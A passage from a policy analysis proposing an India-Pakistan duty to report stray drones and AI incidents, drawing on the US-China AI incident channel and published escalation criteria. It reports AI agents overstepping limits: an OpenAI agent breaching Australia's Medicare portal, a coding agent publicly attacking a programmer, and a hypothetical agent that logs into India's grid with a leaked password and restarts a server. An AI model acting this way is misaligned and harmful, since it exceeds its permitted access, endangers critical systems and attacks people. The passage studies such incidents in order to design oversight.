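Radar should detect most violations by larger drones. A quadcopter flying low through the hills of Kashmir may escape it, and sentries who hear one may disagree about which side of the line it was on. If the quadcopter crashes or is shot down, its memory may hold its route and launch point. This is better evidence than a radar track, and it can include the drone's software. But the side holding the wreck could tamper with the data, so the agreement should let officers from both armies examine the wreck together at a crossing point.

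Marking military drones would help armies identify who owns a drone. Smugglers use drones to carry drugs and weapons across the Punjab border, and an army cannot always distinguish these drones from military ones. Each military drone could broadcast a short radio signal giving its country and a serial number, much as civilian drones do in some countries. A receiver on the other side of the border would pick up the signal within seconds.

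The signal could also announce that a drone had lost contact with its operator. That would be useful after a genuine failure, but an attacker could send the same message to get closer before anyone fired. The signal cannot prove how the drone is being controlled, so commanders would be unwise to hold fire because of it.

Armies have reason to switch the signal off because it reveals the drone's position, and a drone on a secret mission would not send one. They could also copy the other side's signal. Marking would therefore probably work only for larger drones on routine peacetime flights. A distance rule needs no equipment on the drone and applies equally to craft that are piloted, self-steering or off course.

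## Reporting AI-related incidents to a rival

Rules about distance and marking cannot stop every stray drone or runaway program, so rivals also need a way to explain an accident quickly. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, meaning events in which an AI system fails, is misused or acts in an unintended way, and this harms another state or could look hostile to it. This agreement is the closest precedent for a regional duty to report, although the two governments have published very little about how the channel will work.

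### The US–China channel

When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed only that their governments would hold talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). At that stage, he seems to have been more concerned about criminals and terrorists than about one government misreading the other.

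On 20 September, Bessent made a different proposal to China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan. Each country would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel, not as anything like a treaty. China accepted within a week, although the Americans had kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks and China had long wanted to reopen that subject. China may have valued the channel for itself, but the same summit also produced a deal on tariff cuts.

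The White House announced the agreement on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own version the next day. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) promises a channel for "SI incidents", while *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, refers to "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's name for AI in general. But many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far beyond human ability. An official who wanted to avoid reporting a faulty autopilot could point to that narrower meaning.

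Bessent said in New York on 10 November that the channel would be for serious incidents and that the two sides would also exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still under development.

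Trump and Xi were due to work out the details at a regional summit in Shenzhen, according to New Vision's *Nvidia scandal looms over US-China AI talks* (2026). They met there for an hour on 19 November (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, and Xi called for the technology to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). It is unclear how far they settled the practical questions about the channel.

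| | Public by mid-November 2026 | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "AI incidents" or "SI incidents"; Bessent spoke of serious ones | A definition, a threshold or examples |
| Staffing | Bessent has led the American side of the talks | The office at each end, its hours and its authority |
| Response time | Nothing | A deadline for a first message or a reply |
| Military AI | The two militaries plan a separate memorandum on crisis communication | Whether a fault in a military AI system belongs on the AI channel |

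The last row matters most for India and Pakistan, whose most likely incidents involve military drones. The Lahore memorandum's agreement on incidents at sea remains unfinished, which shows the risk of leaving details for later. Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, told the news agency AFP that binding agreements on specific standards may be hard to reach soon. She expects more from exchanges between American and Chinese researchers.

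The channel may also depend on trade. Bessent also leads the trade talks, and the current tariff truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, as Ng notes. A tariff dispute could easily delay work on incident reports. India and Pakistan have almost no trade to dispute, but they also have no regular meetings where officials could settle the details of incident reporting.

### Which incidents are serious enough

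Two governments can agree to report "serious" incidents and still disagree about which incidents are serious. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applies them to ten cases, most of them documented in a public incident database.

An assessor applies the criteria in order and reaches one of three results. "Escalate" means the incident needs international coordination, "alert" means governments should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary.

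| | Question | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was AI a cause? | If not, discard |
| 2 | Do existing rules exclude this field, as some do for military AI? | If so, discard |
| 3 | Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? | Escalate at once, even without confirmed harm |
| 4 | Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones? | If so, assess them together |
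| 5 | What harm has occurred, and how severe is it on a five-level scale? | Level 4 or 5 is severe enough to escalate if the harm crosses borders |
| 6 | Does containment require several countries? | Escalate at level 4 or 5; a less severe case may still merit an alert |
| 7 | Has permanent damage in one country affected others? | Strengthens the case for escalation |
| 8 | Did a near miss reveal a fault that affects other systems or countries? | Alert |

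Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The third criterion follows World Health Organization rules that require a government to report a single case of smallpox without waiting for an epidemic. Gomez and colleagues argue that such early reports are justified when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its consequences.

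The outcome was "escalate" in five of the ten cases. One was an espionage campaign in which hackers linked to China used Anthropic's Claude. The others were large numbers of sexualised fake images made with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm among chatbot users, and two Russian disinformation operations.

Two cases ended in "alert". In one, researchers had found an exposed database containing 1.5 million access tokens on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. In the other, an AI coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work. The three discarded cases were an alleged ricin plot in India, the Israeli army's reported use of AI to identify targets, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

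The criteria worked best for single, severe events in which AI clearly played a part. The cases of fake images and psychological harm consisted of many small events, none of which would have qualified alone, so the assessors had to group them. Even then, neither case reached level 4 in any one category of harm, so the result depended on the assessors' overall judgment. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. Ten cases can show where the criteria fail, but not how often they would fail in practice.

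Governments disagree about whether reporting rules should cover military AI, so the second criterion follows whatever exclusions the law already contains. Gomez and colleagues do not themselves argue for excluding military AI. The second criterion excluded the Israeli case, and it could exclude a stray Indian army drone before anyone considered where the drone was heading. India and Pakistan would have to remove this criterion to get much use from the others.

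The first criterion would also cause trouble. The ricin case was excluded partly because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. An officer who sees a drone crossing the Line of Control can't wait for engineers to decide whether its software was at fault, so a duty to report between rivals should depend on the crossing itself. It should not depend on intent either. Gomez and colleagues considered intent as a criterion and rejected it because investigators can rarely establish it in the first hours.

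Damage thresholds are a poor way for rivals to decide which incidents to report. Under California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, some incidents count as critical only if they kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. European rules for financial firms set lower thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption lasting more than 24 hours. The BrahMos missile that India accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022 would have met none of these thresholds, although Pakistan could have taken it for an attack.

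### What companies do not report

A government can warn a rival about an AI incident only if it knows about the incident itself. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks online with little supervision, broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

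Australia and the United States are close allies, so nobody had reason to fear an American attack. If the two countries had been rivals, officials who found such an intrusion in June could have spent three months believing the other government was behind it. A hotline between the two capitals would have helped only if the company had told its own government what had happened.

The delay was not unusual. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. OpenAI did disclose these cases, whereas Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", which is already a disadvantage for them abroad.

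Gomez and colleagues call the underlying problem "detection asymmetry". Developers are usually the first to see that something has gone wrong, and they have the least reason to report it. Current laws only partly correct this. In most cases, both SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act require a report only after harm occurs, so a breach with minor effects might not qualify. It is also unclear how the eight criteria would apply to the Medicare breach. The agent's developer had arguably lost control of it, which would call for escalation, but the case of the coding agent that attacked a programmer led only to an alert.

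India and Pakistan face a further difficulty because many of the AI models used there come from American or Chinese companies. A company in San Francisco might be the first to notice trouble, and it would be outside the reach of either government. The two governments can more easily regulate the local companies that run the agents. Since 2022, India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, has required companies to report many cyber incidents within six hours of noticing them. That rule mainly concerns attacks on a company's own systems, so India would need to extend it to cover damage that the company's software does elsewhere.

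### A draft duty to report

India and Pakistan could adopt a reporting duty similar to the illustrative draft below. Neither government has proposed it, and its time limits are guesses at what both could meet.

1. Each country will notify the other when it learns that a craft, weapon or program has crossed the border or the Line of Control, or has gained access to the other's power, water, hospital, banking, aviation, nuclear or military systems. This applies to anything that its armed forces, government bodies or companies operate, unless the government ordered the action.
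2. The duty applies whether or not AI played a part, whatever a craft is carrying, and before any harm occurs. Three near misses with the same suspected cause within 90 days also require notice.
3. The first message gives the object or program, its position or the systems affected, its course, whether the sender can stop it, and what the receiver may do to stop it. The sender need not give a cause.
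4. Duty officers under the two DGMOs handle craft and weapons. India's CERT-In and its Pakistani counterpart, PKCERT, handle software. The foreign secretaries' hotline serves as a reserve.
5. Either country may ask about an unexplained event. The other must reply in time, even if only to say that it does not yet know.
6. A notice is not an admission of fault. The receiver will not publish it for 72 hours or use it in a legal or UN complaint. The sender pays for physical damage whatever the cause. A deliberately false notice loses this protection.
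7. Each country will require its companies to report such events to its computer emergency team. It will not fine a company for an incident that the company reports on time.

| Step | Craft or weapon | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Unit or company informs its national duty office | At once | Within 1 hour of noticing |
| Duty office sends the first message | Within 5 minutes | Within 1 hour |
| Other side replies to a question | Within 10 minutes | Within 2 hours |
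| Sender gives updates | Every 10 minutes until the craft is down | Every 12 hours until the program has stopped |
| Sender gives a written account | Within 30 days | Within 30 days |

The fixed times are meant to avoid the vagueness of "immediately" in the 2007 accidents agreement and to prevent another delay like the one over the BrahMos. The limits differ because a drone may reach a base within minutes, while engineers often need an hour to identify whose program is on their network.

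Article 1 excludes deliberate operations because no government would agree to announce its own spying. This exemption weakens the duty to report, since silence could mean that the other government ordered the act or knows nothing about it. Article 5 helps a little by giving each side the right to ask questions. An official who lies in reply takes a greater risk than one who stays silent, because the other side may later prove the lie.

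Near misses count because a fault can often be seen before it causes an incident. If three drones of the same model head for the Line of Control in a month and stop short, a fourth may cross it. Gomez and colleagues take the idea of grouping related events from European financial regulation. They also propose monitoring continuous problems and reacting when they rise suddenly above a normal level, which could suit the constant probing of computer networks. The draft leaves out such probes because India and Pakistan would first need to agree on how to count them.

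The protection against blame follows civil aviation, where international rules make prevention the sole purpose of an accident investigation. Pilots and airlines report more when investigators are not looking for someone to punish. A 72-hour silence about the notice would give both governments some time to agree on the facts before politicians comment. The government receiving the notice could still publish its own radar tracks or computer logs at once.

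There is a precedent for compensating an enemy without admitting fault. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed in the *Vincennes* shootdown of 1988, without accepting legal liability. That settlement took nearly eight years. An automatic duty to pay for physical damage could lead to payment much sooner, although officials would still argue about the amount.

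### A drone across the Line of Control

Suppose an Indian army surveillance drone is flying 10 kilometres from the Line of Control at 90 kilometres an hour when it loses its radio link at 9.10 pm. Its software should turn it towards its base, but a faulty update has given it the wrong coordinates, so the drone turns towards Pakistan. At that speed it will reach the line just before 9.17.

The crew see the drone's wrong turn at 9.12 and alert the DGMO's duty officer at 9.14. He calls his Pakistani counterpart at 9.16, within the five-minute limit. He says that one unarmed drone is heading west at 1,500 metres, that India cannot control it, and that Pakistan may shoot it down. Pakistani gunners do so at 9.22, about 8 kilometres inside their territory.

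The Pakistani officer can check the most urgent parts of the message. His radar shows one aircraft on the course India described, with no others behind it. He has to take India's word that the drone is unarmed, but that matters less because he has permission to shoot it down. If India were using the drone to test Pakistan's defences, it would learn something from the shootdown but lose the drone.

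If the Indian officer had waited for an investigation before calling, Pakistan would have seen a military aircraft enter its airspace at night without explanation. It might have fired on the drone's control station as well as the drone. India does not need to know about the faulty update to make the early call. It can explain the update later in its written account and tell Pakistan whether it has grounded other drones with the same software.

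The call would probably work only in peacetime. In wartime a Pakistani officer would have little reason to trust it, though it might still persuade him to limit any attack to the drone.

### An AI agent in the power grid

In a second invented case, an energy company in Karachi uses an AI agent to gather data on equipment prices. The agent finds a leaked password online and uses it to log in to a control centre for northern India's power grid at 2 am Indian time. It copies some files and restarts a server. For 40 minutes the operators cannot see the readings from 12 substations, but there is no power cut.

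Indian engineers trace the login to a Pakistani address. CERT-In asks PKCERT for an explanation at 3 am. PKCERT replies at 5 am that it knows of no government operation and is tracing the address. The company's staff come to work, notice the agent's activity at 9 am and report it by 10. PKCERT sends India a full first message by 11, nine hours after the agent entered.

For most of that time India has only a Pakistani address and a brief denial, and could reasonably suspect that Pakistan was preparing to cut the power in a future war. The question at 3 am is more useful than the company's report because it gets India an early answer and prompts Pakistan to start investigating. But PKCERT's staff may not know what Pakistan's intelligence services are doing, so India should give their denial limited weight.

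The later message contains better evidence because it includes the password the agent used and the time of each command, which Indian engineers can compare with their own records. A match would prove that Pakistani officials had obtained the agent's logs, but not that the company had acted by mistake, since a state hacker would have kept similar logs. India might be more convinced if it saw the agent's original instructions, but a dishonest sender could rewrite them.

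If the company had waited three months, as in the Medicare case, the reporting duty would have failed almost completely. The promise not to fine companies is meant to prevent such delays, but it will not always be enough. A company may fear its customers' reaction more than its regulator's, and a small one may not know what its agent has done. Governments could require companies to log every outside system an agent enters and to set up an automatic alarm for when an agent enters another country's grid.

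### Uncertain attribution and false excuses

Investigators often cannot quickly determine who was responsible for a cyber incident, or even whether one occurred. Months after a power cut in Mumbai in October 2020, Indian officials disagreed about its cause. The state's home minister suggested that hackers were responsible, while the national power minister blamed human error. Recorded Future, an American security company, had reported that hackers linked to China were targeting the Indian grid.

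AI agents increase the number of parties that could be responsible for an incident. In October 2026, according to New Vision, outside investigators reported that a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent had sought information from a map app. Tencent's AI division said the activity came from its evaluations of other companies' models and that it had found no deliberate targeting. An incident between India and Pakistan might similarly involve an American model that a Pakistani company runs on a rented server in Singapore.

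The draft duty reduces this problem because the country whose company or army ran the agent must report the incident, and that country has the records. The victim does not have to identify the culprit. The reporting country can also say that an agent is "possibly ours" and correct this later. But if neither country recognises the agent, they can only tell each other so.

A government might order an attack and then blame the software. The excuse is attractive because AI systems do behave unexpectedly, and an outsider can rarely show that a particular failure was staged. How believable a report of an accident is depends on how often such accidents happen and how often attackers would lie.

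Suppose that 80 of every 100 peacetime incidents are accidents, and that governments send a notice after 90% of accidents but also falsely report 30% of deliberate acts as accidents. The receiver gets 72 true notices and 6 false ones, so a notice is true 92% of the time. When no notice arrives, 8 accidents and 14 deliberate acts remain, so the chance that an incident was an accident falls from 80% to 36%. When governments usually report accidents honestly, silence therefore looks suspicious, which gives them a reason to report.

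In wartime the proportions might reverse, with only 20 accidents in every 100 incidents. Attackers would also lie more, perhaps 80% of the time. The receiver would get 18 true notices and 64 false ones. A notice would be true only 22% of the time, barely more than the 20% chance of an accident the receiver would have assumed without it.

The duty to pay makes a false excuse more expensive, but it is unlikely to deter a government that has decided to attack. Demands that interfere with further attacks are more useful. The receiver could ask the sender to ground every drone of the same type for 48 hours, and use radar to check whether the sender complies. After a genuine accident in peacetime, grounding the drones would do little harm and engineers would probably recommend it anyway, but a government planning a second wave of attacks would find it much harder to accept.

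### Secrecy

Armies will worry that a report reveals their weaknesses. Telling Pakistan that a certain drone turns the wrong way when it loses its link could help Pakistani engineers jam it. The first message avoids most of this risk because it contains only the drone's position and course, which the other side's radar may already show. The written account is more sensitive, but India could describe the fault as a navigation error without identifying the software.

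Reporting agreements have no good way to handle spying operations that go wrong. If an intelligence service loses control of an AI agent inside a rival's network, notifying the rival would reveal both the operation and how the service got in. The service would probably try to shut the agent down quietly. It might warn the rival only if the agent was about to cause a disaster that the rival would treat as an attack, such as a loss of cooling at a reactor.

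### Forged messages on the line

A reporting line is dangerous if an impostor can use it. The impostor could tell Pakistan that an incoming missile was an accident, or tell India that Pakistan had lost control of a weapon. After the 2008 Mumbai attacks, a hoaxer reached Pakistan's leaders simply by pretending to be an Indian politician. Someone trying this now could use software to copy the politician's voice from recorded speeches. In 2025 an impostor used AI to imitate Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, in messages to three foreign ministers.

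The DGMOs speak every week and probably know each other's voices, but recognising a voice is no longer good evidence of who is calling. Text is safer in that there is no voice to imitate and both sides can examine the exact words. The hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 carried only text, partly because leaders might misunderstand each other in conversation. But an intruder who gets into the system can easily forge text, so both voice and text messages need a separate proof of origin.

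The two offices could use printed lists of single-use codes. The caller reads out the next code on the list, and the person who answers reads the code printed beside it. A forger who guessed a six-digit code would have one chance in a million of being right. For written messages, a computer can combine the message with a secret key to produce a short check value, which changes if anyone alters a word or a coordinate. Washington and Moscow protected their line with secret keys that each country delivered through its embassy. India and Pakistan could hand over sealed lists of codes when they exchange their nuclear lists each January.

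Codes don't prevent false messages from an insider who has the code list, or from a general who lies from his own office. Attackers could also flood or cut the line when it is most needed, so the draft includes a second line. An officer may also dismiss a genuine warning as a deepfake because he does not want to believe it, though a correct code makes that mistake harder to defend.

Officers could test the codes during the Tuesday call so that checking them becomes routine. Reading out one pair might take 20 seconds, during which the runaway drone in the first example would fly about 500 metres.
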